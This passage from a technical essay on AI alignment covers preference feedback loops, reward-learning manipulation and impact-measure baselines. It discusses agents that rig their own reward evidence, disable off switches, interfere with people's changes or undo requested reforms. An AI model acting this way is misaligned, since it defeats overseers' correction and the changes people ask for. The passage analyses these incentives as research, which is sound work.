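Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with language models in every role. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano each held an opinion taken from an online debating forum, for example on whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an authority on the subject and secretly based its views on the group's. In each round, the agents consulted this authority and revised their opinions.

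On all four topics, the group moved to one end of the range of opinions, ending up around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the debate over whether US Supreme Court Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have stepped down earlier, the average rose from near 0.5 to about 0.9 in 200 rounds. Qiu and colleagues report that the convergence persisted across eight runs and with different starting opinions.

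These results show that the loop can produce agreement among programs told to consult and trust the same authority. They are weaker evidence about people, who have other sources of information. The agents received no new facts about the topics, so the simulations cannot show whether the group would have kept its view despite contrary evidence.

#### The conversation data

The remaining evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues reasoned that if people and chatbots reinforce each other's ideas, the range of ideas in users' messages should narrow, and narrow faster when a new version of the model replaces an old one. They mainly measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

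Over the year, diversity fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo. The changes at new versions fitted the hypothesis better, since the main measure turned downwards at all three version switches that could be examined. Some other measures gave less clear results, particularly at the last GPT-3.5-turbo switch.

They also compared messages from each of the most active 1% of users before and after a switch to a new version, allowing for factors such as language and the passage of time. All six measures of diversity were lower after the switch, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. The drop in the main measure was not significant (p = 0.07).

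Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Something else may have changed around the same time, and they could not check whether the new versions had learned from these users. A narrower range of topics also falls well short of lock-in, since people can talk about fewer things without believing anything false or becoming harder to persuade. They recommend randomised trials, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for only some users.

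### Agents that steer their own evidence

The robots described so far have influenced the evidence only as a by-product of doing their jobs. An agent that is still learning what its reward is while trying to earn it may have a reason to influence the evidence deliberately. Suppose a robot reads the dial every evening to find out what temperature the residents want, and earns points for providing it. Because the boiler is old, the robot can earn ten points a night if the dial is set to 18 but only four if it is set to 22. It will earn the most by turning the dial down to 18 in the afternoon and reading it in the evening.

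Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two conditions that rule out different amounts of this. A learning process is *unriggable* if the reward the agent expects to learn is the same, on average, whatever it plans to do. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter:

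P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

Here R is a possible reward, h is everything the agent has done and observed, and μ is a possible environment. The agent's experience can change its belief about which environment it is in, but each environment already fixes how likely each reward is to be correct.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be manipulated. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides which colour it plays, and it earns a reward if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns one if its opponent wins instead. Each colour has a 50% chance of being the rewarded one either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent will make the swap because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

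#### A test with two parents

One test of these ideas uses a small grid, where an agent plays a child choosing a career. Money lies one step to the north and is worth 10 points if the right career is banking. A stethoscope lies one step to the south and is worth 1 point if the right career is medicine. The agent loses 0.1 points with each move. It can learn which career is right by asking its father, who is one step away, or its mother, who is two steps away in the other direction.

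An ordinary learner accepts the answer of whichever parent it asks first. Until it asks, it counts each career as half right. Armstrong and colleagues compared it with a counterfactual learner, which counts a career as right if the mother would have named it had the agent asked her. The table gives the points earned when the mother's answer is correct.

| What the parents would answer | Ordinary learner | Counterfactual learner |
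|---|---|---|
| Mother says banking and father medicine; the agent knows this | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say medicine; the agent knows this | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either; the agent does not know | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but the agent does not know on what | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner already knows that its mother will say banking, but only an answer it has heard counts. It therefore wastes 0.4 points walking to her and back before collecting the money. In the second case, it knows that both parents would say medicine, so it avoids them and takes the money. By its own calculation this earns 4.9 points, because it still counts banking as half right. In the third case, it asks its father because he is nearer, although his answer may be wrong.

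These are tiny worlds with rewards that Armstrong and colleagues chose to bring out the problem. They show what an agent would do if it planned well and its score depended on the reward it ended up learning, but not how often trained systems have such objectives.

#### What the counterfactual rule would do in the house

The same counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, people tell an agent to maximise the reward that will be written in an envelope in an hour's time, so the agent can write in a reward itself. If they instead tell it to maximise the reward that *would have been* written there had they never turned it on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope.

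A robot that reads s0 only once, when it is switched on, meets this requirement for its own actions, because it has not acted yet. The danger returns if it repeats the inference every evening, or if it is replaced, because the replacement starts from an s0 that an earlier robot has shaped. Under the counterfactual rule, the replacement would estimate what the dial would have shown if no robot had ever worked in the house, which in the earlier example brings it back from 99% to 82%. It would need either a good model of the residents or a record of the dial from before the first robot arrived.

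The rule removes the influence of robots but not that of the people with the most access. Without any robot, the keyholder would still have set the dial to 18, and the landlord would still have set it to 17.

Making a learning process uninfluenceable also makes it less flexible. Armstrong and colleagues say that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can influence those people. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. In the house, they would have to decide before switching the robot on whose wishes it should learn and how to weigh them. If they left nine residents out, those residents could not correct the robot later. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for a compromise, a process that is almost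 unriggable but easier to specify and change.

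## Starting-state and inaction baselines in impact measures

An impact measure is meant to prevent damage without finding out what people want. At every step the agent earns its task reward and pays a penalty for how far the world has moved from a baseline:

total reward at step t = r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_t+1; s′_t+1)

Here r is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, s_t+1 is the state that follows, and s′_t+1 is the baseline state at the same moment. The deviation measure d quantifies the difference between the two states, and β sets the penalty per unit of difference.

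*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares a robot that might break a vase with one that has to make an omelette. Breaking either a vase or an egg is irreversible. But walking round the vase takes only a little longer, so a moderate penalty is enough to protect it, while the reward for the omelette is large enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs. An absolute ban on irreversible changes would forbid the omelette however much people wanted it.

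Apart from the task reward, nothing in the formula refers to people's preferences. RLSP has to model what Alice could do, what she knew and how often she made mistakes, and errors in that model lead it to infer the wrong preferences. An impact measure needs no such model, so it cannot lead the agent to treat Bob's mess as a preference or one keyholder's wish as the whole household's. But the designer still has to choose a baseline and a deviation measure, and these choices determine which changes the agent will resist.

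### Three baselines

| Baseline | Reference state at step t | What the penalty protects |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s0 | One fixed state |
| Inaction | The state after t no-ops from s0 | The course events would have taken without the agent |
| Stepwise inaction | The state after one no-op from s_t−1 | Whatever course the agent's last step left under way |

Suppose a robot starts work at noon in a room with a clock and knocks the clock over at half past twelve, which stops it. At one o'clock, the starting-state baseline contains a clock that reads noon. The inaction baseline contains a running clock that reads one, because the robot would not have touched it if it had done nothing since noon. The stepwise inaction baseline contains a stopped clock, because doing nothing for the last step would not have fixed it.

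*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline and pointed out that each choice of baseline involves an assumption about how the world comes to suit people's goals. With a starting-state baseline, the designer assumes that the world was well arranged when the agent arrived. With an inaction baseline, the designer assumes that events already under way will arrange it well, and with a stepwise baseline, that people and other processes will keep rearranging it in response to what the agent does. Impact measures therefore still rely on a version of the claim that people have optimised their surroundings, but designers use it to choose a reference point instead of to infer a reward.

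### Measuring the departure

The simplest deviation measure asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ_r^N]

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y under policy π, and γ_r is a discount for slowness. If γ_r is 1, there is no discount, and R is the probability of ever getting there. The unreachability penalty is then

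d_UR(s_t; s′_t) = 1 − R(s_t; s′_t)

Without a discount, this measure penalises only irreversible changes. The penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent makes one, so an agent that breaks one vase receives the same penalty as an agent that breaks a hundred.

Relative reachability corrects this by counting all the states that the agent has put out of reach:

d_RR(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

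Here |S| is the number of possible states. Suppose a room has two vases and nothing else of interest, which makes four states: both whole, only the left one broken, only the right one broken, and both broken. With both vases whole, all four states are reachable. Breaking one vase leaves two reachable, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both leaves one, for a penalty of 0.75. The unreachability penalty would be 1 in both cases.

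Attainable utility, the measure that Turner and colleagues proposed, replaces states with goals. It takes a set G of reward functions, works out how much of each the agent could earn from the baseline and from the actual state, and averages the differences:

d_AU(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|G|) · Σ_r |V_r(s′_t) − V_r(s_t)|

V_r is the most the agent could earn from a state if r were its reward. The goals in G need not resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random and found that as few as five were enough to discourage side effects in their gridworlds. They explain that the ability to reach one goal is usually correlated with the ability to reach others. Breaking expensive factory equipment, for instance, makes it harder to manufacture almost anything.

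Relative reachability as written penalizes only losses of ability, while attainable utility also penalizes gains, though either formula can be changed to do the opposite. Turner and colleagues penalize gains because an agent that disables its own off switch keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests with the inaction baseline, agents using either measure disabled the off switch when only losses were penalized and left it alone when gains were penalized too. But Krakovna and colleagues add that penalizing gains can make an agent less likely to make changes people would welcome.

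### Interference and the sushi belt

A starting-state baseline works well if the agent is the only thing that changes the world. Otherwise, the penalty also covers changes made by people or nature, and the agent can lower the penalty by preventing those changes, which is called interference.

Krakovna and colleagues built a small gridworld called Sushi to test whether an agent would interfere with a process it didn't start. A conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right after every action the agent takes, and a hungry person eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt, so the task gives it no reason to touch the dish.

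Each agent's score ranged from 0, for taking the sushi, to 1, for the best behaviour, and was averaged over 20 runs. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it had no preference between the routes and usually took the harmless one. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored 0 when the baseline was the starting state. Once the person eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state in which it is uneaten, and the agent can avoid that loss by removing the sushi first.

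The simple unreachability penalty did not have this effect, but only because it never varied. The agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty stayed at its maximum of 1 and had no influence on the agent's choices. The same insensitivity made this measure fail another test, called Box, in which the agent has to push a box out of its way. Any push is irreversible, so the agent received the same penalty for pushing the box into a corner, where it would stick, as for moving it harmlessly aside.

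In a later paper, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave interference a formal definition. Take away the task reward, so that only the added penalty or bonus remains. There is an incentive to interfere if some policy π then earns more from the start than the default policy π′, which usually means doing nothing:

W_π(s0) > W_π′(s0)

In the sushi restaurant, an agent that uses relative reachability with a starting-state baseline would take the food off the belt even if it had no task to do. This would not protect anything people value, because the person at the end of the belt wants to eat the food.

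An agent with a starting-state baseline therefore entrenches existing arrangements by acting to preserve them. In their review of the field, *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) drop this baseline early on because "this level of stagnation does not seem desirable in the real world".

### Inaction and offsetting

An inaction baseline solves the sushi problem. If the agent had done nothing, the person would have eaten the dish, so the baseline also contains an empty plate and the agent is not penalized for it. All the penalties with this baseline came close to the best possible score in the Sushi test. The agent only has to predict that the change would have happened anyway, without knowing who caused it or whether it was good.

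Inaction can also mean that nobody switched the agent on. This differs slightly from a run of no-ops, because a motionless robot in a doorway still blocks it.

The inaction baseline can give an agent a reason to undo something useful it has done. In Krakovna and colleagues' Vase test, a belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken. An intact vase is therefore a departure from the baseline, and the agent receives a penalty at every step until the run ends after 20 steps. It can stop the penalties by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

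Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each of the last 15 steps in which a vase is intact. An agent that leaves the vase on the floor ends with 35 points. An agent that waits two steps and then lets it break ends with 48. In the experiment, relative reachability with a discount for slowness scored 0 with this baseline because the agent waited and then let the vase break. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98.

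Whether the agent offset its actions depended on the deviation measure. When relative reachability ignored delays and counted only losses, the agent kept the vase safe. It could still put the vase back on the belt, so taking it off made no state unreachable and incurred no penalty. With every version that counted gains as well as losses, the agent put the vase back.

| Test and deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
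|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: unreachability | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Sushi: relative reachability | Interfered | Passed | Passed |
| Sushi: attainable utility | Interfered | Passed | Passed |
| Vase: relative reachability, discounted | Passed | Offset | Passed |
| Vase: relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Vase: relative reachability, undiscounted, gains and losses | Passed | Offset | Passed |
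| Vase: attainable utility, losses only | Passed | Mixed | Passed |
| Vase: attainable utility, gains and losses | Passed | Offset | Passed |

In both the Vase and restaurant tests, the starting-state agents kept an object from reaching the end of a belt. They passed only the Vase test, where they had been asked to do this.

These are best-case results. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and reported the one that did best on a score hidden from the agent. They also gave the agents a perfect model of what would happen after a no-op. A designer in a real building would have neither the hidden score nor the perfect model.

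Offsetting matters for entrenchment because the agent restores the arrangement that people asked it to change, possibly long after everyone has adapted to the change. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing an old change can do severe harm, since other people may have made decisions that depend on it. If an agent installs a ramp at a library and removes it two years later, people who moved to the neighbourhood because of the ramp can no longer use it.

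One remedy is to reward the agent for the result instead of the act. If the agent earns 3 points for every step on which the vase is whole, and the penalty is still 1 point per step, keeping the vase whole is worth 2 points per step and the agent has no reason to put it back. Krakovna and colleagues recommended such rewards in 2020. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, see three difficulties with them. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harm in the rewarded states. Many tasks have no single state that counts as finished. And an agent that is still rewarded after finishing the task has a reason to stop anybody from switching it off.

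### One step at a time

The stepwise inaction baseline removes the agent's incentive to offset its own actions. When the agent lifts the vase off the belt, the penalty compares that action with doing nothing and applies once. The next comparison starts with the vase already safe, so leaving it there adds no penalty, while putting it back would add a new one. With this baseline, the agent performed well in the Vase test under every penalty, and no penalty led it to interfere with the sushi.

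However, comparing only the next state misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at the last step, so the penalty never covers the breakage.

Researchers deal with this by simulating the future. An inaction rollout starts from a given state and predicts what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on. The program runs one rollout from the state the agent has produced and another from the stepwise baseline, then compares them. The vase breaks in one and stays whole in the other, so the penalty falls on the action that dropped it. Krakovna and colleagues average over the whole rollout and give later moments less weight:

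RV_x(s_t) = (1 − γ) · Σ_k γ^k · V_x(state k no-ops after s_t)

V_x is the value of a state for one of the things being counted, such as the reachability of a particular state x.

Turner and colleagues calculate how much omitting the rollout can change the penalty. In their example, an agent is shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and the only goal in G is to stay switched on. If the agent disables the switch at the first step, comparing that action with a single no-op gives a penalty of 1, because after the no-op the agent could still have disabled the switch at the second step. Comparing the action with a shutdown gives 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their default γ. Their agent without rollouts did disable the switch.

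Lindner and colleagues note that rollouts usually assume the agent takes its current action and never acts again. A robot about to jump would therefore be penalized for a fall, even if it planned to prepare for the landing.

More seriously, the agent has no reason to undo its own actions when it should. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent must open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With the rollout, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so the broken vase is part of the baseline and letting it break adds no penalty. The agent walks to the shop and leaves the door open. If the deviation measure counts gains as well as losses, closing the door would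 add a penalty, because it saves a vase that would otherwise have broken.

An inaction baseline that starts when the agent does compares the outcome with a house where the door stayed shut and the vase is intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door. Closing the door is also offsetting, but of a kind people want. Krakovna and colleagues therefore changed their recommendation in 2020 to this baseline, combined with a task reward for lasting results.

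Lindner and colleagues try to state the difference as a general rule that an agent should undo changes that were only a means to its task, such as an open door, but keep the consequences of completing it, such as a rescued vase. They suggest that a causal diagram could separate the two, because the consequences of a goal come after it in the diagram. But this works only for tasks with a definite goal, and they conclude that offsetting remains an unsolved problem. Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent plans a short stretch of work at a time and compares it with doing nothing for that stretch. The agent would then close the door on its way out but have no reason to demolish a ramp it built years ago.

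### Decay, injustice and good side effects

Inaction baselines allow people to change things, but they give the agent no reason to help. Suppose a robot that shelves books in a library notices a leak that will soon ruin some old maps. The maps would be ruined if the robot did nothing, so their ruin is part of the baseline. A measure that counts gains penalises the robot for moving a bucket under the leak. A measure that counts only losses lets the robot move the bucket without penalty, but does not reward it for doing so. Under either measure, the robot will let the maps be ruined unless someone has made protecting them part of its task.

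Suppose an agent that schedules appointments for a housing office sees that a tenant will lose her flat on Friday because of a clerical error. She would lose it without the agent, so the eviction is part of the inaction baseline. If her neighbours are about to get the decision reversed, an agent with an inaction baseline will not interfere, whereas one with a starting-state baseline might, but neither has a reason to point out the error.

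Krakovna and colleagues defend this consequence. They grant that doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but argue that the agent does not cause them, "so they don't count as side effects". This is a reasonable answer if the question is what the agent has damaged, but it does not answer a complaint about entrenchment, which includes arrangements that last because an agent declined to change them. The answer is also weaker when the agent has replaced someone who would have acted. If the clerk who used to make the appointments would have noticed the error, the agent's arrival has left the tenant worse off, but the penalty does not include this harm because the baseline has no clerk.

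An impact measure may also discourage changes that would do good. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that discovers a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost while doing its other work. It should do so, but the penalty would discourage it. The strength of this objection depends on the deviation measure. If only irreversible losses count, removing carbon that people could release again incurs no penalty, and the agent is merely indifferent. If gains count too, or if the measure is a plain distance between states, the agent is penalised for every tonne it removes.

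Their other example shows how a penalty can cause harm when it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. An agent runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases compared with an idle plant. One reaction produces a small amount of toxic waste, and another produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen. The agent will choose the toxic one. Changing β does not help, because a high value shuts the plant down and a low value still favors the toxic reaction. To fix the measure, the designer has to specify that people mind poison more than oxygen, which is part of the theory of human preferences that the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

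Naiff and Goel similarly conclude that a useful measure of impact has to include some account of what matters to people. In their extreme example, an agent calculates that its work will slightly unbalance the Earth and shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing everybody would count as trivial compared with that shift.

Impact penalties could also discourage useful changes by language-model agents that operate phones. In the shared-earphones task from *Implicit Intelligence*, the agent passes only if it centres the phone's sound balance, although nobody asked it to. The new setting departs from all three baselines, so the penalty would discourage it unless the measure ignored changes that are easy to reverse.

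### When doing nothing is dangerous

Inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe. This is true of a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. Starting the comparison when the agent takes control does not necessarily help, because the car may already have been moving when the agent took over from a human driver.

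Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road would crash at any moment if the agent driving it did nothing. An agent with a stepwise baseline therefore gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have been spilt in the crash anyway. The agent still doesn't crash on purpose, since its task is to arrive, but the penalty no longer discourages any harm smaller than the disaster that would follow from inaction.

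A designer could replace the no-op with a safer default, such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues say this is hard to define without reference to the task, and Lindner and colleagues call it an open problem for anything that needs continuous control. It would also reintroduce a judgement about what ought to happen, because somebody has to decide that a normal journey keeps to the speed limit and stops for pedestrians. An agent with this baseline will then resist departures from that person's idea of normal driving.

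Chaotic environments cause a different problem. A robot that moves across a yard disturbs the air, and in a few weeks the weather will differ from the baseline. An agent that can predict such effects in detail will find that every action has an enormous impact. Lindner and colleagues argue that it will then do nothing unless β is so small that the penalty no longer prevents real damage. This problem gets worse as the agent gets better at prediction. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two exact courses of events, so that disturbances with other causes average out, but they knew of no method that had done this.

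Choosing β is difficult even in simple worlds. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the run, so the agent loses all its ability to pursue other goals. The researchers scale the penalty so that this total loss subtracts exactly β from the score. Finishing the task therefore earns 1 − β, and an agent with β above 1 never finishes. A cautious designer would start with a high β and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that a single step down may turn an agent that does nothing into one that does harm.

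### Rewarding ability at future tasks

In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues tried to derive a penalty from a reason for minding side effects in the first place. They argue that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. An agent that has broken the vase cannot later put flowers in it. Instead of charging for changes, they pay the agent for the tasks it could still do. In a simplified form, the bonus in state s is

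bonus(s) = β · Σ_i F(i) · γ^N_i(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task will be to reach state i, and N_i(s) is the number of steps needed to get there from s. F(i) is the same for every possible state, so the designer does not have to know what people will ask for.

This bonus leads straight back to interference. Krakovna and colleagues show why with two states, which can stand for a dish on a belt and the same dish after somebody has eaten it. From the first state, the agent could carry out a future task that needs the food or one that needs an empty plate. From the second, it could carry out only the latter. Their proof implies that the agent will protect the dish whenever

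F(food) > (1 − γ) · F(empty plate)

With γ at 0.99, the agent lets the person eat only if tasks that need an empty plate are at least 100 times as likely as tasks that need the food. Keeping options open therefore usually means keeping things as they are, because things left alone can still be changed later, but changes often can't be undone.

To prevent this, they compare the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing since the start. The agent gets credit for a future task only once both could have completed it, so γ^N becomes γ^max(n, n′), where n and n′ are the numbers of steps the real and imaginary agents need. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the imaginary agent needs five steps. The real agent gets 0.59 if it needs five steps or fewer, and 0.43 if its own actions have left it needing eight. If the imaginary agent could never do the task, because somebody has eaten the food, the real agent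 gets nothing for it and has no reason to save the food.

Krakovna and colleagues prove that this rule creates no incentive to interfere if the environment is deterministic, meaning that each action always has the same result. They also tested the rule, and the table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per run. The Vase test uses a different room from the one with the conveyor belt and has a vase on the shortest path. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes around to collect two coins and can get the boxes stuck.

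| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no comparison | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural network, no comparison | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Neural network, compared with doing nothing | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The comparison removed interference without adding side effects. These results are somewhat fairer than those of 2018, because Krakovna and colleagues set β to the highest value at which the agent could still complete its task, without using the hidden score. The exact method ran out of memory on a Sokoban puzzle with three boxes, where the neural network still caused about one side effect per run.

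The proof does not cover environments with random events. Suppose a person walking through the room has a one-in-ten chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not interfere if the person is going to knock it over, and should avoid breaking it if the person is not. To do this, the agent would have to know which case it is in, and Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to arrange that outside a simulation.

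The future-task rule has the same weakness as other inaction baselines when dealing with decay and injustice. It gives the agent no credit for keeping a future task possible if inaction would have made it impossible, so the robot in the library gets no credit for keeping the maps dry. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that F could be learned from people's feedback, which would let the agent give more weight to the tasks people are likely to want. But however highly people valued the maps, the agent would still get no credit for saving them, because the rule would still compare the outcome with inaction.

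### Would an inferred reward interfere?

Krakovna and colleagues also wrote that they would expect RLSP to interfere in environments that change by themselves, because it uses the starting state as a baseline. The toy-train test seems to show the opposite, since RLSP left the train running while a penalty on departures from the starting state led the robot to break it.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "baseline". RLSP uses the starting state, s0, as evidence of human preferences and does not penalise distance from it. The train's movement therefore gave the robot no reason to stop it, and the prediction that the robot would do so was mistaken in that respect.

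The Sushi test checks whether an agent stops a person from making a lasting change, but the train only goes round in circles, and no person in that room was about to make a lasting change that the robot could prevent. RLSP did interfere in the harder battery test by the formal definition of 2020, because the robot kept the train going although its instruction covered only the door. Alice wanted the robot to do this. Interference in this sense can be right or wrong, and an agent with a good inferred reward should sometimes interfere.

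RLSP's behavior in the sushi restaurant probably depends on what had happened there before. If the robot finds four empty plates beside the customer, it would infer that she likes to eat what comes along the belt, and it would leave the next dish alone or even hand it to her. If the dish has only just left the kitchen, nobody has had a chance to take it, so the robot would infer almost nothing and have no reason to touch it.

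The inference can go wrong when a dish has been within the customer's reach for five steps and she has not taken it. Assume that at each step, a customer who did not care would have a 50% chance of taking it, and one who wanted it left alone would have a 5% chance. A robot that began with even odds would then be 96% sure that she wants it left alone, but she may only be waiting for it to arrive in front of her. The 2019 algorithm cannot represent waiting because it gives no value to anything after s0. A robot that acted on this inference might take the dish off the belt, as Krakovna and colleagues predicted.

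Shah said that he and his co-authors did not run RLSP on the Sushi and Vase tests because he thought it would very likely fail. Nobody has been acting in those gridworlds to get what they want, so the starting state, s0, contains no information about preferences. He considered this a fault of the tests, since in the real world people have already acted on their preferences, and RLSP relies on that. He expected that a version of RLSP with good features and a large enough world model could solve most of the tests if they were set in a realistic context.

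That expectation is reasonable, but so far only arguments support it. An experiment to test it would need a restaurant where customers have already been eating for some time, a dish that one of them is about to take, and a robot that can prevent it. The experimenters would need to vary how long the dish had been within reach, since the inference is most likely to fail when people have left something alone for a while and are about to change it. They would also need a second customer with different tastes, because a restaurant has to serve everyone at the belt.

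## One case worked through under four rules

The rules are easiest to compare when the same robot faces the same events under each one. The following case is invented for illustration.

A robot tends an irrigation channel for ten steps. A gate sends 80% of the water to upstream farms and 20% to downstream ones, and at the start none of the water leaks away. The robot can turn the gate, lock it, patch the channel or do nothing. The deviation measure adds up three differences between the actual state and the baseline:

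d = |u − u′| + |v − v′| + |w − w′|

u and v are the upstream and downstream shares, w is the fraction of the water that the channel delivers, and primes mark baseline values. A change from 80:20 to 50:50 therefore counts as 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The size of the penalty, β, is 1 unless stated otherwise.

The stepwise rule uses inaction rollouts with the weighted average from Krakovna and colleagues, so the robot receives a single penalty of about 0.6 for a lasting gap of 0.6.

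### A vote for equal shares

The village votes to share the water equally. The gate will be set to 50:50 from step 3 unless the robot locks it at step 2. The robot has no task here, so its actions depend only on the penalty.

Under the starting-state rule, the robot receives a penalty of 0.6 a step for eight steps, or 4.8 in total, if it allows the reform, and no penalty if it locks the gate. It therefore locks the gate, which is interference. The inaction rule reverses these penalties. The vote would have taken effect without the robot, so the baseline also moves to 50:50 at step 3, and a locked gate departs from it by 0.6 a step.

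The stepwise rule penalizes the robot about 0.6 for locking the gate and nothing for leaving it alone, so the robot leaves it alone. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), for example, still uses this baseline.

Penalizing the robot only once causes trouble if it has to lock the gate for another reason. Suppose it earns 2 points for cleaning the gate at step 2, which requires locking it, and a locked gate keeps the old shares until somebody unlocks it. Under the inaction rule, the robot loses 0.6 for each step the gate stays locked from step 3 on, so it unlocks the gate once it has finished cleaning. Under the stepwise rule, the robot has already been penalized for locking the gate. Leaving it locked adds no further penalty and unlocking it adds about 0.6, so the robot leaves it locked and the village keeps the shares it voted to change.

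An agent with this baseline left the front door open on its way to the shop for the same reason. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives a more dangerous example. An agent driving a car is penalized for a predicted collision with a pedestrian when it accelerates, and then has no reason to brake at the red light.

### A leak

The next event is a leak, with no vote. It cuts delivery from 1 to 0.9 starting at step 3, unless the robot patches the channel at step 2.

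Under the starting-state rule, the robot does better to patch the leak, because it would otherwise lose 0.1 a step for eight steps, or 0.8 in total. The villagers would be glad of this, but the robot has the same reason for patching the channel as it had for locking the gate. If the leak had begun the day before the robot arrived, it would have been part of s0, and the robot would have lost 0.1 a step for repairing it.

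The inaction rule gives the patch itself a penalty of 0.8, since the water would have leaked away without the robot. The stepwise rule gives it a single penalty of about 0.1. The robot lets the channel leak under both rules because it gets no reward for the repair.

The two penalties lead to different behavior when somebody asks for the repair. If the village offers a one-off reward of 0.5 for the patch, the robot with a stepwise baseline does the work and gains about 0.4. The robot with an inaction baseline would lose 0.3 by making a lasting repair, so it either refuses or patches the leak, collects the 0.5, and then reopens it.

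### A reform the village asks for

Now there is no vote and no leak. The village asks the robot to set the gate to 50:50 at step 1 and gives it a one-off reward of 3 for doing so. Nothing else changes, so the starting-state and inaction baselines both stay at 80:20.

| What the robot does | Starting-state or inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Sets 50:50 and keeps it | 3 − 6.0 = −3.0 | 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 |
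| Sets 50:50, restores 80:20 at step 2 | 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 | 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 |

Under the first two baselines, the robot collects the reward and restores the old shares one step later, which is called offsetting. The village's reform lasts for a tenth of the run. Under the stepwise rule, restoring the old shares would count as a second change and bring a second penalty, so the robot leaves the gate at 50:50.

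Krakovna and colleagues recommend rewarding the result at every step. The village would then have to give the agent more than 0.6 points a step, or more than 6 over the run, which is over twice the original reward. At 1 point a step, keeping the reform earns 10 − 6 = 4, while undoing it after one step earns 0.4.

For tasks with occasional one-off rewards, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the robot receives one. After step 1, the baseline would be a gate at 50:50, and restoring the old shares would incur a penalty of 0.6 at each of the nine remaining steps. The suggestion includes a rollout at each restart, so that the robot is still penalized for delayed effects. However, the result depends heavily on when the robot is rewarded. If the village rewards it for cleaning the gate while the gate is still locked, the new baseline contains a locked gate, and the robot again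 has no reason to unlock it.

The robot could also ask whether the village wants the new shares to last, and a yes would settle the question. This follows a proposal by Lindner and colleagues to treat a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback, especially when the penalty conflicts with a reward for the task.

### What the gate shows about the village

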